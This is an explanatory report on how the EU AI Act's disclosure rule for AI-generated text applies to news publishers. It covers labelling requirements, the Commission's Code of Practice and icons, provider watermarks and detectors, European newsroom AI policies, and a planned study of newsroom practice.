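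The Act's references to free expression offer publishers limited help. The 2021 proposal contained an exception for deepfakes where freedom of expression required it. In the final Act, recital 134, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 134* page, says that disclosing deepfakes as the Act requires should not be taken to mean that the AI system or its output impedes freedom of expression. That sentence concerns what a label implies and does not release anyone from using one. The European Commission added "preserving the freedom of expression and credibility of media content" to the stated aims of its July guidelines. A publisher could cite this phrase to support a lenient reading of the exemption, but its stronger argument would be that authorities applying EU law must respect the Charter whatever the guidelines say.

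## What the disclosure must look like, and the voluntary code

A publisher whose text does not qualify for the exemption must tell readers that AI generated or manipulated it, and Article 50(5) of the AI Act regulates how. Readers must get this information "in a clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first exposure to the text, and in a form that meets any applicable accessibility requirements. The Act prescribes no wording, icon or position. The guidelines explain these general requirements, and the Code offers a ready-made label.

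### Clear, distinguishable and in time

In point 142 of its guidelines, the European Commission considers a disclosure clear if people, including those with disabilities, can notice it, access it and easily understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. A clearly worded sentence about AI in the middle of a photo credit would not be distinguishable. Readers must also be able to perceive the disclosure without taking any action to reveal it, so a notice that appears only when someone hovers over a symbol is not enough.

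The wording has to make clear that AI generated or manipulated the text, as "Written by AI" does. "AI-assisted" is doubtful because it could also describe an article whose reporter used AI only for research, a use the text rule probably does not cover.

The duty applies to each text, and each reader has a separate first exposure, so a notice that subscribers saw when they signed up does not cover the articles they read later. The Commission's example for text is a disclosure at the start of the publication. A note at the foot of an article, however prominent, comes too late because the reader has already read the article.

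A notice in the terms of use fails on all these points. The Commission names terms of use, manuals and layers of menus as places where people easily miss information. Even someone who read the terms would learn only that the site sometimes uses AI, not which articles are AI-generated.

Article 50 creates no accessibility requirements of its own. Publishers have to check whether other EU law covers them, in particular the directive on public sector websites and apps and the European Accessibility Act, which covers certain products and services. Publishers that neither directive covers may still have to make the disclosure accessible, because the Commission's definition of "clear" includes access for people with disabilities. For example, an icon that screen-reading software cannot detect would probably fail, because blind readers would not know it was there.

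### The EU icon and equivalent labels

Section 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives deployers more specific instructions. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, "encouraged" for recommendations and "may" for options. Signatories commit to using an EU icon or an equivalent icon or label.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, has developed three EU icons. One combines "AI" with "GENERATED" and is for fully AI-generated content. Another combines "AI" with "MODIFIED" and is for content that AI has partly changed. The third shows only "AI", and a publisher can add its own wording or an interactive layer with more detail. Anyone can use the icons for free and without attribution, whether or not they have signed the Code.

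Newspapers should generally prefer the versions with a second word. Readers could easily mistake the letters "AI" beside a headline for a topic tag, especially above a story about technology. In the Commission's user tests in several member states, participants noticed all the designs well, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Code gives no figures from these tests, so it is unclear how large the difference was.

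An equivalent label can have its own size, colour and typeface, but its main visual element must be the capitalised English acronym "AI". A signatory can use the acronym in the national language only if national law on the use of languages rules out English. A German newspaper that labels a text "KI-generiert" would therefore depart from the Code unless such a law applied, although German readers would understand it and the Act does not require English. The requirement is also in tension with the guidelines, under which notices for children should be in an official language of the country. A children's news site could avoid the problem by using the icon together with a sentence in the local language.

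Signatories must place the label where people recognise it immediately. For text, the Code suggests placing it above or at the top of the text, near the headline, or in a colophon at the beginning. If AI produced only part of an article, the publisher may label only that part. For single words and brief phrases, where a label on each would make the page hard to read, a notice beside the text or at the start of the reader's session can be enough.

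Because of a drafting fault, the Code's definition of the "published text" that signatories must label is narrower than the Act's rule. It covers only text that nobody has reviewed or controlled and for which nobody has taken editorial responsibility. Read literally, this leaves out an unreviewed AI article on a newspaper's website, because the newspaper's owner has editorial responsibility for it. The Act requires a label on that article, because it exempts text only if someone has reviewed or controlled it and someone has editorial responsibility for it. The Code cannot change the Act, so publishers should not rely on the narrower definition.

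### Four places to put a label

On a web article, the label belongs next to the headline or directly above the text. An AI summary of a human-written story needs the label on the summary box, so that readers don't think AI wrote the whole story. If AI wrote the headline or teaser on the homepage and nobody reviewed it, a label on the article page comes too late, because readers see the AI text on the homepage first. A short notice beside the teaser would solve this.

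In a newsletter, each AI-written item should carry its own label at the top, unless AI wrote the whole issue. Many email programs block images until the reader allows them, so a publisher that uses the icon should also write the disclosure in words. Written text also usually stays in the email when someone forwards it.

People usually read social media posts while scrolling, without visiting the publisher's profile or following the link, so the label has to be in the post itself, before the point where the platform cuts off long text. For deepfakes, the guidelines allow deployers to use a platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear and distinguishable, and the same should apply to text. The publisher remains responsible if the tool fails. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says the Code offers "limited comfort" on how transparency will survive in a fragmented online environment.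 A label in the first line of the post at least has a good chance of appearing in screenshots.

A printed article needs the label near its headline. A notice in the colophon, which identifies the publisher, is not enough, because most newspapers print the colophon on a different page from the article. A page of only AI-written election results could probably carry one notice at the top, if it was clear that the notice covered everything below. If an article continues on a later page, it would be sensible to repeat the label there, because the guidelines recommend further disclosure where people may miss the beginning.

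### Procedures and training

Signatories also commit to internal procedures proportionate to their size and resources. They must document how they implement the disclosure duty, and this document can be a general description with real examples of labels. If they regularly publish text that needs a label, they also need a process for checking that labels are present and correct. Media service providers may use their existing procedures and professional standards, but only to the extent that these meet the requirements of the Code and the Act. A newspaper whose style guide does not mention AI labels would therefore have to add rules on them.

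The Code requires signatories to try to ensure that employees and contractors who handle labels know about the duty. It recommends formal training but does not require it, and signatories choose the format and frequency. The recommended subjects include when the law requires a disclosure, when editorial responsibility is involved, and how to correct a missing or wrong label. Newsrooms will probably need to spend the most time on editorial responsibility, because an editor who does not understand the exemption cannot tell which texts need a label.

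The code encourages signatories to let outsiders report labelling errors. If a report is substantiated, signatories must review the case and remedy any breach without undue delay.

### Commitment 4: review and editorial control

Commitment 4 covers text that a signatory publishes without a label under the exemption. The commitment treats established media differently from everyone else.

A media service provider under the EMFA can rely on the exemption by applying its existing review and editorial procedures and professional standards, provided it is already subject to editorial standards and to a regulatory, co-regulatory or self-regulatory framework. A newspaper that follows a national press code would normally meet these requirements. A one-person political newsletter might be a media service provider but belong to no such framework. Its author would then have to follow the rules for other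 signatories.

Those signatories commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility. The policy can build on existing processes and should be proportionate to the organisation's size and resources. It must include at least the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff that ensure that, before publication, the text is adequately reviewed or controlled and editorial responsibility is assumed.

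Signatories do not have to document the review of each text. This is the main difference from the first draft, which the Nordic journalists' unions had objected to. Signatories may still record details such as the type of review or what the AI system did. But they must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, unless these are already public. The contact can be a person, a company or a function such as "head of communications". Under the Code, Commitment 4 does not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

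A research centre with an AI-assisted blog could fit the policy on one page. It might name the centre as the responsible organisation, list the two researchers who check posts, and require one of them to compare each draft with its sources before it goes online. A policy alone does not meet the Act's standard of review, so a cautious signatory will also keep some record for its most sensitive texts, even though the Code does not require one.

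### What signing brings

An organisation joins the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind it, and it can sign only the section that applies to it. In return, supervisors will concentrate on whether it has followed the Code. They may also treat the commitments it has carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. If a signatory opts out of part of the Code, it loses these advantages for that part.

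A publisher that does not sign the Code can comply by other means but must explain why they are adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the publisher's own measures with those in the Code. The German newspaper with the "KI-generiert" label, for example, could explain that its wording differs from the Code's but appears above every unreviewed AI text in a language its readers understand. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, because authorities will know less about their labelling.

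Signatories to the Code commit to using an English acronym and publishing an editor's contact details, subject to the Code's exceptions. The Act does not mention the acronym or require the contact details, and the guidelines only recommend the latter. This makes it hard to fully accept the European Commission's claim, in its questions and answers on the Code, that the Code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. The added burdens are small, but a publisher should know about them before signing.

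Signing the Code offers little to a newspaper that reviews everything it publishes. It has no AI texts that it must label, and Commitment 4 refers it to the procedures it already has. The Code is more useful to a company or public body with no editorial tradition, which would otherwise have to design its own procedure and defend it.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's official list had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 had signed Section 1, for providers, and 219 had signed Section 2, for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

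Few of the deployers that signed Section 2 are news publishers, and those that are easy to identify come from Lithuania and Greece. The Lithuanian signatories are the news sites 15min, Delfi, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt. The Greek signatories are Alter Ego Media, which owns the newspapers *Ta Nea* and *To Vima*, and the sites Dimokratia.gr, Estianews.gr, Eleftheria.gr and Antinews.gr. Dealnews.gr and Thitanews.gr also appear to be news sites. Even counting those two sites, news publishers make up only about 5% of the deployers on the list, which includes no major national newspaper from Germany, France, Italy or Spain.

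The list does not include reasons for signing or not signing. The low number fits the view that newspapers relying on the exemption gain little from the Code, but some may object to it in principle or not have decided yet. It would be wrong to infer that a newspaper missing from the list breaks the rule, or that a signatory publishes unreviewed AI text.

### Labels and machine-readable marks

The publisher's label is separate from the machine-readable mark that the AI provider adds. A reviewed article may carry the mark without a label, and an unreviewed article may need a label even if its mark has disappeared.

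| | Label | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds it | The deployer, usually the publisher | The provider of the AI system |
| Who can perceive it | Any reader | Someone with the right detector |
| Effect of human review | Not needed if the exemption applies | None; the provider must still mark the output |
| What it indicates | AI generated or manipulated the text | A particular provider's AI probably processed the text |

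Text can be marked with metadata, which is information about the file stored alongside the words, or with a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words. Files such as PDFs and Word documents can contain metadata, but plain text in a chat window or on a web page has no place for it, so the Code requires only a watermark there.

*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) explains how the watermark works. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several reasonable options. The watermark uses a secret key to divide those options into two groups and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. No single word shows that the text is watermarked, but a detector with the key can count how often the model chose from the favoured group.

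A simplified calculation shows why length matters. It assumes that an ordinary text takes half its words from the favoured group by chance, and a watermarked text takes 60%. The table shows how far the count of favoured words in a watermarked text is above chance, in standard deviations, the usual size of random variation. The last column assumes that an editor replaces half the words without knowing the key.

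| Length | Expected by chance | Watermarked text | Watermarked text after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 | 120 (2.8 standard deviations) | 110 (1.4) |
| 1,000 words | 500 | 600 (6.3) | 550 (3.2) |

The edited short text is almost useless as evidence, because nearly one in ten ordinary texts would score as high by chance. The edited long text still stands out. Real systems are more complicated but have the same problem with short texts. The Code therefore does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, the units in which language models process text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives this as roughly 150 words. Many AI-written headlines, captions and news briefs will have no watermark.

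Copying and pasting keeps a watermark, because the words stay the same, but usually removes metadata. Heavy paraphrasing or translation can destroy a watermark, although a second AI system that translates the text may add its own. Providers who sign the Code must make their marks withstand word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation as far as technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated rounds of editing weaken the signals until nobody can cleanly separate the human and AI contributions. The paper discusses automated fact-checking, but a news article that passes between a reporter, an AI tool and two editors raises the same difficulty.

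### Watermarks in current models

Anthropic began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide on 2 August 2026, according to Stan. Uuk's summary of the company's later announcement refers to text from "future Claude models", so output from older models may have no watermark. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID, which Google already uses for most of its own AI-generated text. Anthropic says the mark adds no hidden characters, does not noticeably affect quality, and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or conversation.

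OpenAI followed on 5 October. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations" and announces access to detection, starting with researchers. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the mark covers text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken it. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in. A publisher with an in-house writing tool may itself be the provider of that tool, so it should not assume that the output is already marked.

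Newsrooms cannot yet easily check texts for all these marks. The Code lets providers restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, but these include media organisations and fact-checkers, who must get free access. Claude's detector was still in private preview in early November, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide to AI watermarks. Each provider's mark also needs a matching detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

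### Reviewed text that still carries a mark

As detectors become available, outsiders will find AI watermarks in newspaper articles that have no label. Suppose an AI system drafts a 900-word report on a hospital budget, and a reporter checks every figure but changes only a few sentences. The newspaper takes editorial responsibility, so the report needs no label, but the watermark will probably survive. A rival or a suspicious reader could present the detector's result as proof that the newspaper concealed its use of AI.

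A watermark does not show whether a person reviewed the text. Anthropic states only that marked content "may have been processed by Claude", and Stan points out that a text carries the mark even if Claude merely proofread, translated or summarised someone's own writing. In a light proofread, the model mostly repeats the writer's words, so the mark may be too faint to detect, but a thorough polish could leave a clear one. A human-written article could also test positive because it quotes a long press release that a company wrote with AI. It is up to supervisors to decide how much weight a detector's result should carry as evidence.

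If a newspaper ran an approved article through another AI tool to remove the watermark by rephrasing the text, that would be a substantive AI change after approval. The newspaper would lose the exemption and have to label an article that previously needed no label. Ordinary editing by a person does not have this effect, even if it weakens the watermark.

A newspaper is better off preparing for the question. It can publish a short explanation of how it uses AI and who checks the results, and keep enough information about sensitive articles to show that a person reviewed them. It can also label reviewed articles voluntarily, which would make the detector's finding unremarkable. The label should mention the review, for example "Drafted with AI and checked by our editors", because "AI generated" alone would make the article look like one that nobody had reviewed.

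## How European newsrooms read the rule

Many European newsrooms had rules on AI well before August 2026. These rules are often based on the same idea as the exemption, that a person checks the text and the publisher is responsible for it, but they are not necessarily interpretations of the AI Act. Some date from 2024, two years before the Commission explained what it means by human review, so an outlet may comply with the text rule without having considered it. The policies go beyond the law to different degrees, mostly because some publishers label text that a person has reviewed and others see no reason to.

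### ORF's rules for text

Austria's public broadcaster, ORF, refers to the Act by name in its labelling rules. The current version of its *KI-Guidelines* dates from 24 July 2026, four days after the Commission approved its own guidelines and nine days before the text rule took effect. ORF requires a label on AI-generated or AI-edited text unless its editors have both checked it and taken responsibility for it before publication. ORF thus applies the exemption's two conditions, including the one that the Commission's overview page leaves out.

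ORF probably adopted this reading in October 2025 or earlier. Its version history lists July changes to the sections on general principles and on the placement and form of labels, but none to the section on when to label.

People write the texts that ORF publishes, except in defined cases such as reporting about AI itself. In news and information, editors may use AI to shorten or polish ORF's own journalism and to write headlines. They must treat the result like unverified source material, even if the AI worked only from an ORF text. Someone must verify the facts and sources, check for plagiarism and approve the text.

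ORF sorts uses of AI in its information programmes by traffic-light colours. Yellow marks cases that an editor decides individually, but the rules for text contain only permitted and prohibited uses. ORF prohibits automatic publication without human involvement. Except on social media, it also prohibits using AI to adapt a report that is complex or longer than a minute for another channel, such as turning a television report into an online article. This is stricter than the Act, which would allow the conversion and require no label if an editor reviewed the result.

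Live subtitles are the main exception to ORF's requirement for a human check. Its AI board, which includes representatives of the programme departments and the editorial staff, accepted unreviewed subtitles because they make more programmes accessible. The subtitles must carry the notice "KI-erzeugt" ("AI-produced") at least every five minutes. The law may not require any label, since subtitling resembles transcription, which probably counts as minor editing. If it does, a viewer who switches on just after the notice could read unlabelled subtitles for nearly five minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to inform people at their first exposure, although the Commission asks for repeated disclosure during live broadcasts only "where possible".

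ORF also gives automated translations of its online articles as an example of text that may need a label, which belongs at the top of the article. The Commission's guidelines leave unclear whether such translations need one, and ORF has taken the stricter view. Readers have to request an AI translation, for example by clicking a button, so that they can tell it apart from ORF's journalism.

ORF's "human in the loop" principle would not by itself qualify a text for the exemption. It requires a person at the start and end of every use of AI, but for online services that person can be a member of the audience, and a reader who clicks a translation button has not reviewed the translation. ORF does not claim that the reader has, since it provides for a label on unreviewed translations. If only the reader who requested a translation can see it, the text may not count as published, and ORF's label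 would then be voluntary.

### Relying on review

The German news agency dpa has newsroom rules that come close to the Commission's standard, although they refer only to applicable law and do not name the AI Act (dpa, 2026). Under the rules, as of June 2026, the agency does not distribute editorial content produced entirely by AI. A journalist first creates and verifies an original report, which AI can then turn into an audio script, a list of questions and answers or a summary. A journalist must review each version and verify its facts before publication.

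Because dpa checks every version separately, it does not have to argue that the review of the original also covers the summary. Other newsrooms may have to make that argument when AI changes a text after approval. The agency also considers AI tools unsuitable for the final verification of facts, and the Commission likewise does not accept automated review.

The rules also matter to the newspapers that run dpa's reports. If a dpa journalist has properly reviewed an AI summary, a newspaper that publishes it unchanged has no unreviewed text to label, though it has to trust dpa that the review was done properly. The agency also applies its rules to freelancers and makes team leaders responsible for their compliance. That probably makes dpa the deployer when a freelancer uses AI in work for dpa, but it also gives the agency the control it needs to claim the exemption.

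France Médias Monde (2025), France's public international broadcaster, follows the formula "Humain > Machine > Humain". A person must decide on each use of AI, and a person must validate the result. Nothing created by or with AI may appear without rereading, verification and editorial approval. This goes further than the exemption, which requires either review or control. According to the guide, most generative tools also merge information without referring to its sources. An editor who verifies a draft thoroughly may therefore have to find the sources again, which can take longer than reading the draft.

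*KI-Leitlinien für die Redaktionen* (2024), from the private German trade publisher dfv Mediengruppe, anticipated much of the present rule. The publisher labels automatically produced content that it publishes without editorial review. It also wants its audience always to be able to tell authentic photos, video and audio from AI creations. Similarly, editorial review can exempt text from the Act's disclosure rule, but not deepfakes. Whether dfv's practice still matches the law depends on what its editors count as a review. A desk that gave text only a quick read in 2024 would now have to check the facts or label the text.

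Small outlets can have equally specific rules. The French local news site Citoyens.com lists four permitted uses of AI in its *Charte d’utilisation de l’IA au sein de la rédaction* (2024). Journalists may use AI to look for news, if they verify what they find at its source, and to suggest corrections before a professional journalist's final reading. AI may also propose summaries for sharing articles on social media, but a professional journalist must reread them. Finally, it may convert speech to text or text to speech, if a member of the newsroom verifies the result.

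Of these uses, only the summary clearly produces new text for the public. The charter requires "relecture" (rereading) for summaries, but verification for news searches and transcripts. Journalists may well routinely compare the summary with the article. But if rereading means only checking the language, it would not satisfy the Commission, and a summary of a political story would need a label.

### Labelling more, or generating less

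Belgium's magazine publishers have promised more than the law requires. Their association's charter, WE MEDIA (2026), places all editorial and commercial communication under human control and supervision. Under the Act, such review would normally exempt a text from disclosure if it covered the text's substance. The charter still requires a clear notice on anything AI has generated in part or in full, partly on the grounds that readers have a right to know.

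The suggested notice is "créé à l'aide de l'IA", or "created with the help of AI". This is accurate and useful as a voluntary label on a reviewed article. It would be less accurate on an unreviewed article that AI wrote alone, because "help" suggests that a person did most of the work. A publisher can therefore label more articles than the rule requires and still word the few compulsory labels badly. The phrase "in part" will also cause arguments, since a strict editor could apply it to an article with one AI-written headline.

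Radio France has mainly restricted what AI may produce. Its *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) prohibits using AI to generate text, sound, graphics or video "ex nihilo", or from nothing. It allows exceptions for educational content about AI and its uses, under human supervision, including work against disinformation and internal experiments. The ban rules out articles that a chatbot writes from a prompt, which are the most obvious candidates for a label. It does not clearly cover summaries or rewrites, because the AI then works from existing text. The text rule covers both, so Radio France could still need the exemption or a label for them.

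In its main charter, Radio France also promises its listeners full transparency about its AI practices. This promise is broader than the Act's requirement but less precise. The broadcaster might fulfil it by publicly explaining how it uses AI, without identifying which texts AI had worked on.

Until March 2026, *The Guardian*, published in the United Kingdom, barred generative AI from creating text or images for direct publication, except in specific circumstances. According to State of Digital Publishing, it now permits limited uses, such as suggesting image descriptions, transcribing audio and analysing parliamentary documents, with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. The AI Act covers *The Guardian* only insofar as it foreseeably reaches readers in the EU. Most of the listed uses would not trigger the Act's disclosure rule for text anyway, because they produce research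 material or very short texts.

Commercial reasons can also keep AI-written articles off a site. Martin Schori, then deputy publisher of the Swedish tabloid *Aftonbladet*, told the newsletter News Machines that readers resisted the paper's experiments with such articles. They said they could get AI summaries from Google and came to *Aftonbladet* to avoid them. A label would not have answered this complaint, because the readers already knew that AI had written the articles and did not want them.

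The table compares the policies. The last column applies the Commission's guidelines to them and assumes that staff follow the rules.

| Organisation | What AI may do with text | Who checks | Result under the text rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORF (Austria, public broadcaster) | Shorten and polish ORF's journalism, write headlines | Editors verify facts and approve | Exempt; ORF labels unreviewed text |
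| dpa (Germany, news agency) | Make new versions of a journalist's report | A journalist reviews and verifies each version | Exempt |
| France Médias Monde (France, public broadcaster) | Help with editorial production | Staff reread, verify and approve | Exempt |
| dfv Mediengruppe (Germany, private publisher) | Support editors; some automated content | Editors, except for automated content | Exempt if editors check the substance; dfv labels unreviewed content |
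| Citoyens.com (France, local news site) | Suggest corrections and social media summaries | A professional journalist rereads | Exempt if the rereading covers the facts |
| WE MEDIA (Belgium, magazine publishers) | Serve as a tool, not an author | People supervise all content | Often exempt, but members promise a label |
| Radio France (France, public broadcaster) | Nothing from scratch, except content about AI | People supervise the exceptions | Few texts affected |
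| *The Guardian* (United Kingdom, private) | Describe images, transcribe, analyse documents | People oversee; a senior editor gives permission | Mostly outside the rule |

Readers of an AI summary of a council story would see these differences. ORF and dpa would publish the summary without a label once a journalist had checked it. A Belgian magazine that followed its association's charter would add a notice even after an equally thorough check. The magazine's readers would learn more about how the text was produced, but would have no reason to trust it less.

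### What remains vague for editors

The policies are easier to compare with the law now than when most publishers wrote them, but editors still face difficult judgements. Piasecki and colleagues pointed out many of these uncertainties in 2024. A project on AI disclosure in text journalism, published by the Austrian news agency APA, found that the Act leaves considerable room for interpretation on AI-generated and AI-assisted articles, unlike on visual media. The project links this to vague wording in the guidelines of well-known media organisations. That criticism applies more to the Belgian phrase "in part or in full" than to dpa's rules, which specify who must check what and when.

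The project also describes journalists as authors with "narrative autonomy", meaning freedom over how they tell a story, which AI can restrict. If an AI system chooses the angle, the order of events and the closing quotation, and an editor confirms the facts, the exemption still applies even though the AI system made most of the decisions that gave the article its character. A newsroom that cares about authorship would need its own rule for these decisions, because fact-checking does not cover them.

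In *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), which Journalism Funders Forum published ten days after the rule took effect, the media researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi considers regular professional editorial practice enough to count as editorial control, and she refers to the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) for the meaning of that term. She adds that each person's responsibilities must be clear, and that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

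Her reference to the EMFA helps only partly, because that law does not specify how closely an editor must examine one AI-written article. Her advice about individuals is stricter than the Commission's guidelines, under which a company can be the responsible party. It is still good advice for a small outlet. If three people share the editing and nobody knows who approves AI drafts, each may assume another has checked them. A written rule would help prevent that.

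Software suppliers will also influence how newsrooms apply the rule. *A newsroom's survival guide to the EU AI Act's Article 50*, from the publishing-software company Labrador CMS, tells customers that substantive editing by a journalist makes a label unnecessary, and that each translation needs a separate review. The company has announced that publishers will be able to set one disclosure policy for a whole site, let editors decide for each article, or add a notice automatically whenever AI was involved.

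The same article can be labelled under one of these settings and not under another. Automatic notices would put a label even on carefully reviewed articles, as the Belgian charter does. Leaving the decision to editors fits the exemption better, since the duty to disclose depends on what happened to each text, but an editor can forget to add the label. A cautious publisher could label AI drafts by default and let an editor remove the label only after a review. If the editor forgot, the article would carry an unnecessary label, which is a much smaller problem than a missing one.

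### Human oversight under pressure

Most of these policies depend on people having time to check. The journalist Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics for the Reuters Institute in 2026. They came from 13 countries, including India, Nigeria and Argentina as well as countries in Europe. In almost every newsroom she contacted, human oversight was still the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees described it as strained. She did not select a representative sample, so her interviews help explain how the strain arises but cannot show how common it is.

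Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish public broadcaster YLE, saw the problem in middle management. "That middle manager level is super packed," she said. These editors already handle daily assignments and the quality of stories, and she had to ask them to take on AI governance as well. An editor-in-chief would normally delegate editorial control to the same editors, so the exemption's most important task may fall to the busiest people in the newsroom.

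The interviews cover reviewer fatigue at the Indian site Scroll and the doubts of Veronika Macurova Krizova, Czech Television's first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer, about how the exemption will work. She described the temptation not to open an AI system's sources, and how easily a journalist can go one step further and end up with an almost finished article. A policy that permits AI for research but requires people to write the text may fail because a journalist who starts with a question about a budget may have 600 usable words about it two prompts later.

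The Reuters Institute distinguishes newsrooms by how formally they govern AI. In some, journalists use chatbots without a policy or oversight, often because the organisation lacks resources. Others have written principles, committees and a requirement for human checks. A few larger broadcasters, including YLE, the BBC and Czech Television, have dedicated staff or teams for responsible AI. Published policies come almost by definition from the better-organised newsrooms, so they are a poor guide to how outlets without policies use AI.

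A survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, cited in the article, found that 57% had no AI representation in their organisation. Efficiency was the most common measure of success, with 42% reporting time saved. That measure can work against the exemption because careful fact-checking reduces the time AI saves, which gives editors who have to report hours saved a reason to keep reviews short.

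Some managers want oversight that covers more than single articles. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, distinguishes between a person checking one output and looking for patterns across all of them, and expects the second to become increasingly necessary. James Fletcher of the BBC gives the example of a translation system that uses male pronouns too often, which a person can detect by checking 10,000 texts but not by checking one.

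This is a limit of the review that the Act's exemption requires. An editor could properly check each of 10,000 translations and still miss a bias that an analyst could find without reading any article closely. The analyst's work is worthwhile, and Lindskow presents it as an addition to individual checks. But only the editor's work would count towards the exemption, so it would be a mistake to replace those checks with the analysis and continue to publish without labels.

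The managers are also concerned about AI companies' use of published journalism, which the text rule does not address. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at *Der Spiegel*, said that the magazine now breaks up its work and gives the pieces to an AI system outside its control, which reassembles them and attaches the magazine's name. "We scream," he said. *Der Spiegel* is not the deployer of such a system, and an answer that only the user who asked can see is not published. A reader may see the magazine's name on a text that no one there has reviewed, and the text rule gives neither of them a remedy.

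### The first study of newsroom practice

Policies and interviews do not show systematically how newsrooms apply the rule. The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), a non-profit that researches media ownership and governance, is studying how European news organisations interpret and implement the text rule, and how visible their arrangements are to the public. The study excludes deepfakes.

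The researchers want to know what outlets disclose publicly about AI, review, control and editorial responsibility, and how newsrooms describe when they label AI-generated text and when they rely on the exemption. They will then compare outlets by ownership, editorial governance and national media environment, and follow how practices change during the rule's first year. MJRC regards comparing public disclosures with newsrooms' own accounts as the study's central contribution.

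One of the three sources of evidence is a review of each country's legal and regulatory environment. Researchers record which authority supervises the rule, whether the state has designated it, what role the media regulator has, and how a member of the public could complain. They also look for national guidance on Article 50, press council guidance on AI, and known signatories of the Code. This should help separate a newsroom's own choices from its circumstances. For example, an outlet whose policy doesn't mention the Act may be in a country where nobody has issued guidance.

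The second source is an audit of what each outlet shows the public. Researchers look for an AI policy and record what it permits, whether it mentions the Act or the Code, and how it describes review and responsibility. They note the wording and position of any disclosures in a sample of the outlet's material, as well as AI features such as summaries, chatbots and translation tools. They keep an archived copy or other local capture as evidence for each observation. They also record anything they cannot determine, and MJRC treats the amount of uncertainty as a finding about how easily readers can understand an outlet's arrangements.

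The third source is a questionnaire and interviews. They cover what outsiders cannot observe, including who uses generative AI, what happens before publication, and whether the reviewer can reject or substantially rewrite a text. Asking about the reviewer's power is especially useful because the Commission's definition of editorial control includes the power to reject. Researchers will also ask who carries legal responsibility and whether the rule changed anything. Participation is voluntary and can be anonymous. MJRC will report the answers as the newsroom's own description, without claiming to have verified them.

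The voluntary interviews will probably make newsroom practice look better than it is, because outlets that publish AI text without reading it have more reason to decline than outlets with a careful procedure. Anonymity may reduce this bias but cannot remove it.

### Hungary, Romania and Germany first

The first stage covers a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany. Two researchers examine every outlet independently. If they disagree about whether a page describes editorial control, either the question needs better wording or the page is too vague to classify. The stage is meant to establish which questions researchers can answer reliably, how long each outlet takes to examine, and whether a larger study is feasible.

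The guidelines' download page still had no Romanian version in November, so a Romanian editor who didn't read English or another EU language well had less help with the rule than a German editor. If Romanian outlets prove less specific about human review, that may reflect poorer access to guidance as well as attitudes to transparency.

The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) proposes to extend the study to ten countries by adding Slovakia, Bulgaria, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the Netherlands. It chose the ten to cover different media systems and enforcement environments. In each country, the sample would include public broadcasters, leading private outlets, politically owned or state-aligned outlets, online-only media, regional and local media, a news agency and an aggregator. Using the same mix of outlets would allow comparisons between, for example, state-aligned outlets in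 two countries. The sample would not be representative, and MJRC does not intend to generalise beyond the outlets it examines.

The study's timing limits what researchers can learn about the rule's effects. MJRC published its project page on 12 August 2026, when the rule already applied. Researchers can use repeated audits to track changes between autumn 2026 and summer 2027, but they have to rely on archived pages or editors' memories for a comparison with the months before August. ORF's version history helps with this comparison because it dates each change to the labelling rules. Researchers have much less evidence when a newsroom overwrites its policy without a date.

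The center said it would publish a first report in November 2026, covering the regulatory situation, early findings on public disclosures and what could be observed with its method. It also promised to publish the research instrument and its earlier drafts. As of early December, it had published the study's design but not its results, so there are no figures yet on how many European outlets label AI text or rely on the exemption. The wider audit, the newsroom interviews and an open dataset are due in 2027.

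### Why the study uses no AI detectors

The researchers do not run articles through detection software or draw conclusions from their style, because MJRC considers detection of AI text too unreliable to support findings. Suppose, for example, that 90 of an outlet's 1,000 articles are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of human-written articles. It would flag 81 AI-written articles and about 9 human-written ones, so one accusation in ten would be false. If only 20 articles were AI-written, it would flag 18 of them and about 10 human-written ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

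Detectors can still be useful for estimating how much AI text is published overall. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* applied one to 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and classified about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at smaller local papers and for topics such as weather and technology. Errors on individual articles matter less for such an estimate, especially if researchers know the error rates and correct for them. The European study did not use a detector, so it does not measure how much AI text its outlets publish.

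Even a perfect detector could not identify a breach of the text rule because, like a watermark, it would not show whether an editor had checked the article. This is the better reason for MJRC's choice because it will still hold if detection improves.

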